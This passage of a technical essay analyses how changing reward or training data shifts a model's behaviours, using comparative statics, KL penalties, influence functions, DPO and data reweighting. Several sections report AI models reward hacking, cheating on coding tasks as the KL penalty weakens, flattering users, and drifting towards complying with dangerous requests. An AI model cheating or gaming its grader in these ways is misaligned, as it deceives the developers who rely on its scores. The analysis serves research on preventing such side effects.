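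Rewards for admitting ignorance allow a sharper test. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave a model 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. On mathematics problems, wrong answers fell from 11.4% at λ = 0 to 6.25% at λ = 1 and 2.75% at λ = 10. Between the last two settings, correct answers fell from 87.6% to about 63%. The two-sided bound allows a fall of between 3.5 and 35 points, and the actual fall was about 25. (This ignores a small penalty for badly formatted answers.)

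When Mohamadi and colleagues scored every model under every penalty, the model trained for a given penalty came first in only three of five cases. On logic puzzles, the model trained at λ = 20 stopped answering altogether. The basic inequality still held, since a model that never answers is never wrong. But the λ = 20 training run had clearly missed the optimum, because the model trained at λ = 10 would have earned 0.559 per puzzle under the λ = 20 penalty, while a model that never answers earns 0.

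*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) offers a mechanism for such failures. If answering every question loses reward on average, training pushes the probability of answering towards zero. As the model answers less, the training signal for learning which questions to answer weakens, and the KL penalty pulls the model back towards the reference model less strongly. The model can eventually escape, but this may take an extremely long time.

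Training can also change a model's accuracy, which makes thresholds hard to predict. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a small model answered 70.1% of problems correctly before training, so abstaining should have been the better choice once the penalty λ exceeded 2.34. At 1.25 times that penalty, the trained model still answered 94% of the time, because its accuracy had risen past the 75% needed to make answering worthwhile. At four times the threshold, it abstained even on problems it had always solved before, which can't be optimal if it could still solve them.

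## When strengthening one incentive raises or lowers other behaviours

The revealed-preference inequality implies that more weight on brevity can't make an optimally trained model less brief, but it doesn't predict how the model's accuracy or candour will change. Predicting these side effects requires knowing whether the behaviours help or hinder one another. Economists call the relevant theory monotone comparative statics. Donald Topkis proved its basic result in 1978, and *Monotone Comparative Statics* (Milgrom and Shannon, 1994) gives conditions that are both necessary and sufficient.

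### Complements and substitutes

Suppose a coding model can write its own tests and report the limitations of its code. The grader adds a bonus t if the model writes tests. The table gives invented scores for two situations. In the first, the tests find faults that make the report worth reading. In the second, the grader rewards a report, but a length limit leaves too little room for the code if the model does both.

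| Output | Score if complements | Score if substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Tests only | 0.40 + t | 0.40 + t |
| Report only | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.45 + t | 0.35 + t |

In the first situation, the best choice is neither tests nor a report when t is below 0.05, and both when t is above it. The bonus for tests therefore makes the model start reporting limitations, although nobody raised the reward for reports. In the second, the best choice switches from only a report to only tests when t passes 0.15, so the same bonus stops the reports.

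To state the difference generally, write x ∨ y for the choice that takes the larger amount of each behaviour from x and y, and x ∧ y for the choice that takes the smaller amount. An objective is **supermodular** if

f(x ∨ y) + f(x ∧ y) ≥ f(x) + f(y)

for every pair of choices. With x as tests only and y as a report only, the left side is 0.95 + t in the first situation and the right side is 0.85 + t. In the second situation these totals are reversed.

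Raising the parameter t must also never reduce the advantage of a higher choice over a lower one, where "higher" means at least as much of every behaviour. An objective with this property has **increasing differences**. By Topkis's theorem, the optimal set rises with t if the objective is supermodular and has increasing differences, and the available choices include x ∨ y and x ∧ y whenever they include x and y.

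The theorem compares sets of optima using the **strong set order**. Set B is higher than set A if, for any a in A and b in B, a ∨ b belongs to B and a ∧ b belongs to A. When each set has one member, this means that the optimum doesn't fall. When there are ties, two training runs could still pick optima that move the wrong way, but strict versions of the conditions rule this out.

Milgrom and Shannon's conditions are weaker because they concern only which choice scores higher. **Single crossing** requires that if a higher choice scores more than a lower one at some t, it also does so at every higher t. Its lead may shrink from 0.30 to 0.10 as t rises, which increasing differences would forbid. Quasi-supermodularity is the matching condition on the behaviours. It requires that if x scores at least as much as x ∧ y, then x ∨ y scores at least as much as y, and that the same holds when "more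 than" replaces "at least as much as" in both places.

The proof is short. Let x be optimal at t and y at a higher value t′.

1. Since x is optimal at t, it scores at least as much there as x ∧ y.
2. By quasi-supermodularity, x ∨ y then scores at least as much as y at t.
3. By single crossing, the same is true at t′. Since y is optimal at t′, so is x ∨ y.

A similar argument shows that x ∧ y is optimal at t. Neither argument uses a derivative or a point halfway between two choices, so the objective needn't be smooth or concave. The optimum can jump, as in the table, but it jumps upwards.

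Two objectives can each satisfy the weaker conditions while their sum does not. This matters because a training objective is usually an average over many inputs plus some penalties. Adding objectives does preserve supermodularity and increasing differences, so Topkis's older conditions are often more useful for trained models.

Substitutes need no separate theory when there are only two behaviours. In *Comparative statics with adjustment costs and the le Chatelier principle*, Dekel, Quah and Sinander (2024) use a trick from Milgrom and John Roberts and reverse the sign of one behaviour. If we replace "reports limitations" with "omits the report", the second situation becomes supermodular, and the theorem correctly predicts more tests and more omissions. For a firm, the same trick shows that a lower wage raises employment and, if machines and workers are substitutes, lowers the number of machines.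 The trick fails for three behaviours that are all substitutes for one another, because whichever ones we reverse, at least one pair are still substitutes. A bonus for the first behaviour directly discourages the other two, but a fall in either of them encourages the other, so the net effect on each could be a rise or a fall.

### Comparing only two training runs

Developers often train a model twice, under two rewards, and want to compare only those results. *A Comment on "Monotone Comparative Statics"* (Amir and Rietzke, 2025) shows that this comparison requires weaker assumptions. Finding a third objective that lies between the two is enough, and only this middle objective has to be quasi-supermodular. It lies between them if any higher choice that beats a lower one under the first objective also does so under the middle one, and any that does so under the middle one also does so under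 the second.

One of their examples compares a research subsidy with an emissions tax for a polluting firm whose output and research spending are complements. The firm chooses at least as much of both under the subsidy as under the tax. The middle objective is the firm's profit with neither policy.

Suppose one grader for the coding model deducts points for tests and reports, and another adds points for them. The original scores, without a bonus, are the middle objective. If those scores look like the first situation in the table, the second grader produces at least as much of both behaviours as the first grader does, however it combines the points for them. For example, it might add 0.12 for including at least one of the two. A report then makes tests worth less, so the new objective isn't quasi-supermodular. Milgrom and Shannon's theorem therefore doesn't apply, but Amir and Rietzke's does.

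### When changing course is costly

The taxed firm cut its output from 40 units to 35 when the government imposed a tax of 10 dollars. If changing output by d units costs d² dollars, the firm cuts only to 37.5. If it faces the same cost again each year and doesn't plan ahead, it moves to 36.25 the next year and 35.63 the year after, approaching 35 without passing it. If any change costs a flat 20 dollars instead, the firm goes straight to 35, because the move raises its profit by 25 dollars before that cost. At a flat cost of 30 dollars, it stays at 40.

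Under the Le Chatelier principle, which Samuelson adapted from chemistry to economics, the response to a change is larger in the long run than in the short run. Dekel and colleagues prove this under very weak assumptions about the cost of adjustment. The chooser starts from x₀, an optimum for the old parameter. After the parameter rises, the chooser maximizes the new objective minus the cost of moving away from x₀. The objective must satisfy single crossing and quasi-supermodularity.

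- If cancelling all the increases in a planned change, or all the decreases, never raises the cost, then the chooser still moves upwards.
- If shrinking any part of the change towards zero never raises the cost, then the chooser also stops at or below the new optimum without costs.

As before, the chooser doesn't overshoot, except possibly when there are ties. If it did overshoot in some behaviour, trimming that behaviour back would not raise the cost and, because the behaviours are complements, would not lower the score. The trimmed choice would therefore be at least as good. The cost can be lumpy, or even infinite for some changes. Its shape affects how fast the chooser moves but not in which direction.

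With a single behaviour, the response also grows steadily as the penalty for moving weakens. A weaker penalty favours larger moves over smaller ones, so the penalty's strength is itself a parameter that satisfies single crossing.

### Does the KL penalty act like an adjustment cost?

In KL-regularized training, the reference model resembles the starting point x₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. Whether the theorems apply depends on how we order policies. If outputs lie on a single scale, such as length, we can call one policy higher than another when, for every point on the scale, it is at least as likely to produce an output beyond that point. Dekel and colleagues use this ordering to model a person who chooses how optimistic to be about future income, with a KL penalty for departing from realistic beliefs. They find that the penalty meets the weaker condition,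 which determines the direction of the response, but not the stronger one.

Their counterexample also applies to output length. Suppose the reference model gives short, medium and long outputs a probability of one third each. A policy with probabilities 1/4, 0 and 3/4 has a KL divergence of 0.54 from it. A policy with probabilities 1/8, 1/8 and 3/4 shifts further towards longer outputs, but its divergence is only 0.36. A larger shift can therefore have a smaller divergence, so the general Le Chatelier theorem does not apply.

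When behaviours lie on a single scale and the reward rises along it, lowering β in the formula for the KL-regularized policy multiplies each behaviour's probability by a factor that also rises along the scale. The whole policy therefore shifts toward the higher end. The proof assumes that the network can represent any policy and that training reaches the optimum.

A behaviour can become more common and then less common as the KL penalty weakens. The coding model with three options, and no penalty for cheating, makes honest attempts 70% of the time before training. The optimal rate is 73.5% at β = 1, 40.8% at β = 0.1 and almost zero at β = 0.01. Honest attempts increase under a strong KL penalty because the model gives up less often, but cheating displaces them when the penalty is weak. A developer who saw honest attempts increase under a strong penalty would be badly wrong to expect them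 to keep increasing under a much weaker one.

A weaker KL penalty also does not always strengthen the response to a later change in the reward. When the penalty for cheating rose from 0 to 0.10, the coding model's cheating rate fell far more at β = 0.1 than at either β = 1 or β = 0.01. The Le Chatelier principle compares responses from the same starting point, but here the starting points differ because β determines how much the model cheats before the change.

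The analogy with short training is looser still. Dekel and colleagues prove a version for a sequence of short-sighted decisions, like the firm's yearly cuts, and a training update is also small and short-sighted. But an update changes the weights, and I know of no reason to expect the objective to be supermodular in them. The claim that longer training pushes every behaviour further in the same direction is therefore a conjecture, and it isn't always true. When Viswanathan and colleagues trained models on rewards that favoured hedging, correctness rose at first and then fell.

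### Paying for what the grader measures

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 multitask model is the classic account of how incentives can have harmful side effects. A worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. Higher pay for the measured tasks draws effort away from the rest if the tasks are substitutes. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) defines tasks as substitutes when effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on another. For example, if schools pay teachers for test scores, teachers may neglect whatever the tests leave out. Weak incentives, or even a fixed wage, can then work better than strong ones.

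Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this model to AI. A trained AI model divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities of its output, each with diminishing returns. Its behaviour reflects a mixture of the grader's weights and the designers' own values. Suppose there are two equally valuable qualities, each equal to the square root of the effort spent on it, and the grader measures only one. The designers would want a 50–50 split of effort. If the mixture is half and half and the grader's weight on the measured quality equals the designers', the split is 80–20 in favour of the measured quality. If the grader's weight doubles, the split becomes 90–10.

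Wang and Huang conclude that neglect of unmeasured qualities is inevitable, but this depends largely on their assumptions. With a fixed budget, more effort on one quality means less on the others. Topkis's theorem would require a model that can split its effort 80–20 or 20–80 to be able to choose 80–80 as well, which the budget rules out. The available choices fit the theorem only if we reverse the scale for one quality, so that less effort counts as more. Wang and Huang accept that effort on one quality may also improve another, and argue that this only weakens the distortion. If the overlap is strong enough, though, a higher reward for the measured quality could improve the unmeasured one too. Whether a real model's behaviours compete in this way is an empirical question.

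### Reasoning training and instruction-following

Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, tested how rewarding a model for correct answers affects whether it follows instructions. They took 420 problems from existing mathematics benchmarks and added instructions that a program can check, such as answering in Chinese or avoiding commas. They trained several base models with this reward. For Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks rose from 13.6% to 28.4%, while the share of problems on which the model followed every instruction fell from 16.0% to 10.5%.

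The multitask model predicts this pattern, but the fall was 23 problems out of 420. In the three other base models, strict instruction-following fell by only two to eight problems. Adding a reward of 0.1 for using the markers that separate reasoning from the answer brought Qwen2.5-7B's strict instruction-following back up to 14.5%, with somewhat lower accuracy (24.8%).

The closest thing here to a limited budget may be the length of the reasoning. Fu and colleagues trained a smaller reasoning model with different caps on output length. Raising the cap from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens increased accuracy from 28.7% to 39.8% and reduced strict instruction-following from 19.0% to 14.3%, with a small reversal in between. They suspect that long reasoning puts too much text between the instruction and the answer. When they repeated the instruction at the end of the reasoning, Qwen3-32B followed it 59.3%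 of the time instead of 43.8%, but its correctness fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The weights were the same in both cases, so the model was already able to follow at least some of the instructions it had missed.

*ReasonIF* (2025) found that several open reasoning models followed instructions about their reasoning less than 25% of the time, and did so less often as tasks got harder. This shows a widespread weakness, but the paper didn't compare models before and after training, so it can't show that rewarding correctness caused the weakness.

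Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, trained two base models on mathematics and tested them on general instruction-following prompts. Average success rose in every case, by 6.5 percentage points for Qwen3-8B-Base on the IFEval benchmark. But the share of prompts that this model failed on all 32 attempts also rose, by 9.8 points. Training had made its results more consistent from one attempt to the next.

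Wei and colleagues also trained in the other direction. If mathematics and instruction-following are complements, rewarding either should improve the other, but training on instructions did not improve mathematics. It made the models less likely to solve competition problems within 4 to 32 attempts, and when it followed mathematics training, it sharply reduced average success on mathematics. The two behaviours look like substitutes in both directions when measured by at least one success in 32 attempts, but like neither complements nor substitutes when measured by average success. Each configuration had only one training run, so the signs of these effects are provisional.

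The conflict seems to start in the first few words of a response. After training on instructions, the models tended to answer immediately instead of working step by step, and Wei and colleagues found that changing the opening changed how often a model solved the problem. Adding a KL penalty while training the mathematics model on instructions produced the trade-off expected from an adjustment cost. Of the strengths tested, 0.12 preserved most of the model's mathematical ability but gave the smallest gains in instruction-following, while weaker penalties only delayed the loss of mathematical ability.

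Sometimes the objective doesn't determine whether another behaviour will increase or decrease. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for correct answers placed in a box, then asked it to put its answers after four hash signs. Before training, it complied with this request 95.5% of the time. In four of five training runs, which differed only in their random seed, compliance fell by 35 to 74 percentage points, and nearly all the failures used the box instead. In the fifth run, compliance rose by 2.5 points. The training prompts had asked only for boxes, so a model that always uses a box and a model that uses whatever format the user requests earn the same reward. Theorems about the optimal set therefore can't be used to predict which of these models training will produce.

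### Checking for complementarity before training

A developer can start by checking whether two behaviours are complements in the reward. To do this, the developer takes some outputs, writes versions of each with neither behaviour, each one alone, and both, and scores them as in the table of tests and reports. The behaviours are complements if the scores for "both" and "neither" add up to more than the other two scores. With more than two behaviours, every pair has to pass this test at every setting of the others.

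The reference model also matters. Under a KL penalty, r + β log π_ref has to be supermodular. This is the reward plus a term that is larger for combinations of behaviours the reference model is more likely to produce. Richard Holley's 1974 theorem, used here in place of Topkis's, then implies that retraining shifts the whole distribution of behaviours upwards if the change in reward never favours less of any behaviour. This assumes that the reward depends only on the listed behaviours and that the network can represent any policy.

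If the current model is already optimal for its reward, we can use its outputs to check whether the condition holds. Suppose it writes tests in 40% of its outputs, and reports limitations in 50% of those but only 20% of the rest. It then reports limitations in 32% of all outputs. A bonus that depends only on whether an output includes tests doesn't change the 50% and 20% rates, so if it raises the share of outputs with tests to 90%, the share that report limitations rises to 47%.

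The prediction is less reliable when the reward varies within each group, because a few extreme scores can then reverse the direction, as with sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy for that side effect, which is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward of every answer that endorses the user's mistake. With the right amount, this gives the policy closest to the ordinary trained one among all those no more sycophantic than the original model. If all such answers earn 0.2 more than corrections, the amount is 0.2. They have not tried this in training, and it depends on a sycophancy detector that stays accurate while the model is optimized against it.

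These checks work one prompt at a time. With an unrestricted policy, rewarding answers to mathematics problems would not affect responses to other prompts, so the changes that Wei and colleagues measured on general instructions must come from weights that all the prompts share. To detect such changes, a developer would need short trial runs in both directions, with more than one seed. A developer who had run only the fifth seed in Chang and colleagues' experiment would have concluded that training on boxes was harmless.

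## Estimating small responses from derivatives

The taxed firm sells half a unit less for every extra dollar of tax, and we can find that figure without solving for the new optimum. At the best output, the slope of profit, 80 − 2q − t, is zero. Another dollar of tax lowers the slope by 1, and each unit cut from output raises it by 2, so cutting half a unit brings it back to zero. We can apply the same calculation to a network's weights. In principle, it predicts how a revised objective changes any behaviour, even on prompts unrelated to the training prompts, because the same weights produce the responses to both. However, it relies on assumptions that are false for large networks, and much of the research develops ways around them.

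### The implicit function theorem

Suppose training minimizes a loss L(w, t). The gradient g lists the slope of the loss in each weight, and at a minimum every slope is zero. Now change t by a small amount δ. With the weights fixed, the gradient changes by about δ · ∂g/∂t. Moving the weights by Δw changes it by about H · Δw, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how the loss curves. For the new weights to be a minimum, the two changes must cancel:

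H · Δw + δ · ∂g/∂t = 0, so Δw = −H⁻¹ · (δ · ∂g/∂t).

**The change in the weights is minus the inverse Hessian times the change in the gradient.** The implicit function theorem justifies this formula if the gradient is zero at the starting point and varies smoothly around it, and H is invertible there. Then, for every t close enough to the old value, exactly one nearby setting of the weights has zero gradient, and that setting moves smoothly with t at the rate given by the formula. Multiplying Δw by the gradient of a behaviour gives the change in that behaviour.

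The formula divides the change in the gradient along each direction by the curvature in that direction. A gradient change of 0.1 moves the weights by 0.01 where the curvature is 10, and by 10 where it is 0.01. The weights therefore move most in the flattest directions, and a move as large as 10 may well leave the region where the approximation holds.

If the revision adds a small term δ · c(w) to the loss, with δ > 0, the gradient changes by δ∇c and, to first order, c changes by −δ · ∇c·H⁻¹·∇c. This change can't be positive at a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. The revealed-preference inequality gives the same sign, but this formula also estimates the size of the change.

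### What large networks violate

The formula requires a zero gradient, an invertible Hessian, and a small change. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that modern networks usually don't meet the first two conditions. Developers stop training before the gradient reaches zero, and the networks have more weights than they need, so many settings of the weights fit the data equally well and the Hessian has no inverse.

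A network with two weights shows how the Hessian H can lack an inverse. Let the network's output be w₁w₂ and its loss ½(w₁w₂ − t)². At t = 1 the weights (1, 1) are optimal, but so are (2, 0.5) and any other pair whose product is 1, so H has no inverse there. If t rises to 1.1, the weights could move from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1), (1, 1.1) or any other pair whose product is 1.1. The output must rise to 1.1 in every case, but w₁ could take many values, so the response of a behaviour that depends only on w₁ is not determined.

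The usual fix is damping, which adds a small number λ to the curvature in every direction. In this example, with a tiny λ, both weights rise by 0.05, the smallest change that works, and the predicted output is 1.1025. But damping also shrinks the response. With λ = 2, each weight rises by only 0.025, and the network makes about half the required adjustment.

Researchers also replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation that has no negative curvature for the usual losses. Because the Hessian of a model with a billion weights has 10¹⁸ entries, they approximate the product of the matrix's inverse and a gradient without ever writing out the full matrix.

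### Influence functions

An influence function applies the formula to a single training example. The parameter is the weight of that example in the loss. Removing one example z out of N changes the loss on a test example by approximately

∇ℓ(test) · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z) / N,

where ℓ is the loss on one example. Statisticians developed the method in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to machine learning in 2017. It would let a developer estimate the effect of dropping any example without retraining.

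For simple models such as logistic regression the estimates match retraining well. For neural networks they often don't, and Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch to five sources. Most of it came from three of them:

- Retraining starts from random weights, while the formula describes a small move from the current ones.
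- Damping holds the weights near their current values.
- The original training had not converged, so retraining also picks up the effect of training for longer.

The other two, the linear approximation and the approximate inverse, were at least ten times smaller for most networks. So the estimates were fairly accurate for a different problem from the intended one, in which we make the current model fit one example less well while penalizing any change in its weights or its other predictions. The solution to that problem is an optimum with an adjustment cost, like that of the firm that pays to change its output.

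Such an answer can help find mislabelled or influential examples, but it doesn't forecast the result of retraining. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) adopted it for language models, using the damped Gauss–Newton matrix. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that, even when the aim is only to find relevant data, a training example can score highly because it shares some incidental feature with the test example, and that evaluations on pre-training data had not checked for this. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice.

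### Differentiating the training run instead

A more successful approach differentiates through the training process. The final weights result from a long sequence of updates, each of which depends smoothly on the data, so the chain rule can carry a derivative back through all of them. This method does not assume that the trained model is an optimum, so the gradient need not be zero, and it does not require inverting the Hessian.

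Plain gradient descent shows how the two approaches differ. Take a direction with curvature h, a learning rate η, and a revision that adds a constant push p to the gradient. After T steps the weights have moved by

p · [1 − (1 − ηh)ᵀ] / h, where the superscript T is the number of steps.

If the changed objective adds a constant push p along a direction with curvature h, the implicit function theorem predicts that the weights will move by p/h. After 1,000 steps of gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.01, the actual move matches this prediction when h is 10. When h is 0.01, the theorem predicts a move of 100p, but training has moved the weights by only 9.5p. In a perfectly flat direction, p/h is undefined, while training moves the weights by 10p.

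In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) computed this derivative exactly. They removed random sets of training examples, retrained, and compared the resulting test losses with those predicted from the derivative. When they removed 1% of the data, the rank correlation was 0.96 for a small image classifier, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

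The method requires a fixed random seed and data order, so it predicts how one particular training run would have gone. The training procedure must also respond smoothly to the data weights, which can require modifying it. Accuracy falls as the change grows, for instance when 20% of the data is removed. Each test example takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduced this computation by measuring well-chosen combinations of test examples and reconstructing approximate estimates for the rest.

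The accuracy of these estimates also depends on the optimizer and the learning rate. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found that existing formulas assumed plain gradient descent, although nearly all developers use AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each weight's updates according to its past gradients. For GPT-2, accounting for AdamW raised the correlation with the true effects from 0.48 to 0.84 at one learning rate. For Llama 3.2-1B, the correlation fell from 0.67 at the lowest learning rate they tried to 0.28 at a rate twelve times higher. Each training step adds an error that grows with the step's size, and these errors accumulate until training ends.

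Long runs from scratch are harder still. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained models of 86 million and 152 million weights on web text and arithmetic. For the smaller model, the derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5% with every step backwards. Over 30,518 steps that compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, and nearly half the scores overflowed. Capping the growth gave finite scores, but they correlated only 0.17 to 0.22 with retraining. Over windows of 100 steps, the method reached 0.86 to 0.99 on the larger model. (The ranking of individual examples did not carry over to other training runs, which raises the separate question of how far responses repeat between runs.)

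Another test by Lee and colleagues shows what a small change does not reveal. Some of the arithmetic data consisted of worked examples. Some of these were among the most helpful pieces of data and others among the most harmful, and their average score was close to zero. Yet when the researchers deleted all of them, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they deleted the same amount of data at random. The worked examples used the same format as the test, which accounts for some of the effect, but a developer relying on the average score would have expected almost no effect.

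All of these experiments used fixed training data. In RLHF and RLVR the model trains on its own outputs, so changing the weights also changes the data, and a small change can make the model sample a different token. I expect derivatives through such a run to be much less reliable.

### When preferring a response makes it less likely

The implicit function theorem has a more specific use with preference data. When a developer adds a comparison to a DPO dataset in which response y is preferred to response z, y sometimes becomes less likely, although one would expect it to become more likely.

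Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, prove what does hold. Let s_y be the score that the model gives y. In DPO this is β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. Give the new comparison a small weight ε. Suppose that the current weights are a minimum of the loss, with zero gradient and positive curvature in every direction, and that the weights can affect the gap s_y − s_z. Then

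change in (s_y − s_z) ≈ ε · k · d·H⁻¹·d,

where d is the gradient of the gap. In DPO, k is the probability that the model currently gives to the opposite verdict, so surprising comparisons have more effect. Everything on the right is positive, and **y gains on z**.

If both training runs reach the global optimum, the revealed-preference inequality gives the same direction for a change of any size. The theorem also gives the size of the response and applies to a minimum that is only local.

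Neither argument says anything about y on its own. Its score changes by about

ε · k · ∇s_y·H⁻¹·(∇s_y − ∇s_z),

which is negative when the weights that raise y raise z even more. The model can then widen the gap most easily by lowering both. Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models*, show that this happens even in a linear model with two weights. Let response a score w₁, response b score 2w₁ and response c score w₂. Preferring a to b pushes w₁ down, which lowers the score of a.

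For example, suppose a language model can respond to a dangerous request by refusing in one of two ways, a or b, or by complying, c. Let the probability of each response be proportional to the exponential of its score, with w₁ = w₂ = 0 initially.

| | Before | After w₁ falls to −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal a (preferred) | 33% | 24% |
| Refusal b | 33% | 9% |
| Compliance c | 33% | 67% |

The model has learned the comparison, since a is now 2.7 times as likely as b. It has also become twice as likely to comply, although no one compared complying with any alternative.

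Razin and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and found it in real language models. Training a model to refuse unsafe prompts could shift probability from the preferred responses to responses with the opposite meaning. They traced this to pairs whose preferred and rejected responses were too similar. This fits the formula, because when the two gradients are nearly the same, the small difference between them can point in almost any direction relative to ∇s_y.

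Bareilles and colleagues looked for the effect in six Llama models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.2 1B. They trained each with DPO on a public preference dataset and compared scores before and after each gradient step. The scores of both the preferred and rejected responses sometimes rose and sometimes fell. Base models behaved as expected somewhat more often, but not consistently. These results confirm that the problem occurs, but they don't test the theorem, because it compares two minima and the experiment followed single gradient steps.

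DPO may well not have such a minimum, because if a network can get every comparison right by ever larger margins, the loss keeps falling without reaching one.

### Conditions and remedies

Bareilles and colleagues identify conditions that would rule the problem out. For scores, strengthening the preference for y over z can't lower y's score or raise z's if a push on any response moves that response at least as much as it moves any other, where ∇s_y·H⁻¹·∇s_z measures how strongly a push on y moves z. For probabilities, it is enough that y gains on every other response, including z. Both conditions hold if each response has a separate score. But a language model's responses share weights, and the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length, so Bareilles and colleagues consider each condition very unlikely to hold.

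A condition for a single gradient step is easier to check because it needs no Hessian. A small enough step on the comparison raises y's score if ∇s_y·(∇s_y − ∇s_z) is positive. In the example with two refusals, this product is −1.

There are several remedies, none of them a general guarantee:

- **Filtering the data.** Razin and colleagues score each pair by how similar the model's internal representations of its two responses are. Removing the most similar pairs prevented the loss of refusals in their experiments.
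- **Changing the loss.** Some training losses depend on the preferred response's own probability as well as on the gap, which puts them outside the theorem. By the revealed-preference inequality, more weight on the log-probability of preferred responses can't lower its average at the optimum, though it could still fall for some of them.
- **Restricting the model.** Fageot and colleagues prove that a class of linear models always responds in the expected direction. One example scores a video by adding a score for its channel to a score of its own. The proof needs fixed descriptions of the alternatives with a special structure, so it doesn't extend to language models.

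### Averaging over nearby weights

Another way to avoid the inverse Hessian is to average over many weight settings instead of studying a single optimum. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) give each setting w around a trained model a probability proportional to exp(−κL(w)), multiplied by a factor that declines with distance from the trained weights. κ sets how strongly the average favours a low loss L. A susceptibility is 1/κ times the rate at which the average of some quantity φ changes when the data changes slightly.

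Changing the data adds a small term h · ΔL to the loss, which multiplies the probability of each setting by exp(−κhΔL) before rescaling. The covariance formula for policies therefore carries over, with a minus sign because L is a loss:

susceptibility = −Cov(φ, ΔL).

To estimate the response, researchers run gradient descent with added noise, which keeps the weights moving around the trained model, and record how φ and ΔL vary together. This doesn't require retraining the model or inverting a matrix. It also works when the loss is flat in some directions, because the factor that penalizes distance from the trained model keeps the weights close to it.

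If the loss is quadratic and φ and ΔL are linear, the two approaches agree, and κ times the susceptibility is exactly the influence formula with damping. When the loss isn't quadratic, the average can reflect the shape of the loss across a whole region, whereas the Hessian describes only one point. But developers train a single model, so using the susceptibility to forecast retraining assumes that training tends to find the solutions with the most weight in the average. This hypothesis has some evidence behind it.

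Baker and colleagues first used susceptibilities to study how a small language model works. The model had 3 million weights and 16 attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. They measured how each head responded to different kinds of data. The pattern of responses identified the induction circuit, a group of heads that continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Pythia-14M, which has 14 million weights, and found 510 interpretable groups of tokens to which the model responded in similar ways. The groups remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion weights.

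### Patterning

Susceptibilities predict how a change in training data affects a model, so we can also use them to look for data that produces a desired effect. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) collect the susceptibilities in a matrix χ, with one row for each quantity to be changed and one column for each training example. To first order, changing the example weights by dh changes the quantities by χ · dh. Wang and Murfet choose the smallest dh for which χ · dh equals the target change.

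They first tried to control the induction circuit in the 3-million-parameter model, training four models at each setting. Giving the relevant tokens no weight almost entirely prevented the circuit from forming. Doubling or quadrupling their weight made it form earlier and more strongly.

A second experiment used small models that judge whether a string of brackets is valid. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. One checks that the brackets are properly nested, and the other checks only that there are as many opening as closing brackets. Strings such as "))((", which the training data leaves out, show which rule a model has learned. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find the kinds of string that affect the two solutions differently, added more of each kind to the training data, and trained 100 models on each resulting dataset.

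| Training data | Mean accuracy on the revealing strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| Modified to favour counting | 0.004 |
| Modified to favour nesting | 0.497 |

Both changes worked in the intended direction, but the second did so for an unintended reason. Wang and Murfet meant it to make the counting solution more complex, as measured by how tightly the data constrains the weights around that solution, but it made both solutions less complex, nesting more so than counting. They suggest the changes may have been too large for a first-order formula. A successful result therefore doesn't show that the predicted mechanism produced it.

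*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied the method to a reward model built from Gemma 2 9B. Like many reward models, it favoured long and heavily formatted answers. The benchmark RM-Bench measures this bias by having a reward model choose between correct and incorrect answers written in different styles. In Easy comparisons the correct answer is longer or more formatted, and in Hard comparisons the incorrect answer is. The original reward model chose correctly in 87.6% of Easy comparisons but only 42.4% of Hard ones, below the 50% expected from chance.

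The researchers computed susceptibilities, which measure how each of 74,508 training pairs affected the losses on the Easy, Normal and Hard questions. They then reweighted the pairs to raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss, and retrained. Over five seeds, Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points (standard error 1.2) and Easy accuracy fell by 14.0, so the overall score barely changed. Accuracy on a second benchmark, RewardBench 2, fell by 1.4 points. Reweighting by length alone overshot the target and lowered RewardBench 2 accuracy much more, so the susceptibilities contained more information than length did.

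One severe side effect was a 44.1-point fall in accuracy on Easy questions about requests that sound unsafe but deserve an answer. This happened largely because the method had cut the average weight of 2,112 training pairs to 0.27. In these pairs a long, helpful answer had beaten a short refusal, so they presumably looked like evidence for preferring length. Restoring their weights to 1 reduced the fall to 13.3 points without weakening the main result. A more detailed target, with separate goals for each subject, nearly eliminated the side effect, but it raised Hard accuracy by less (10.2 points) and lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points.

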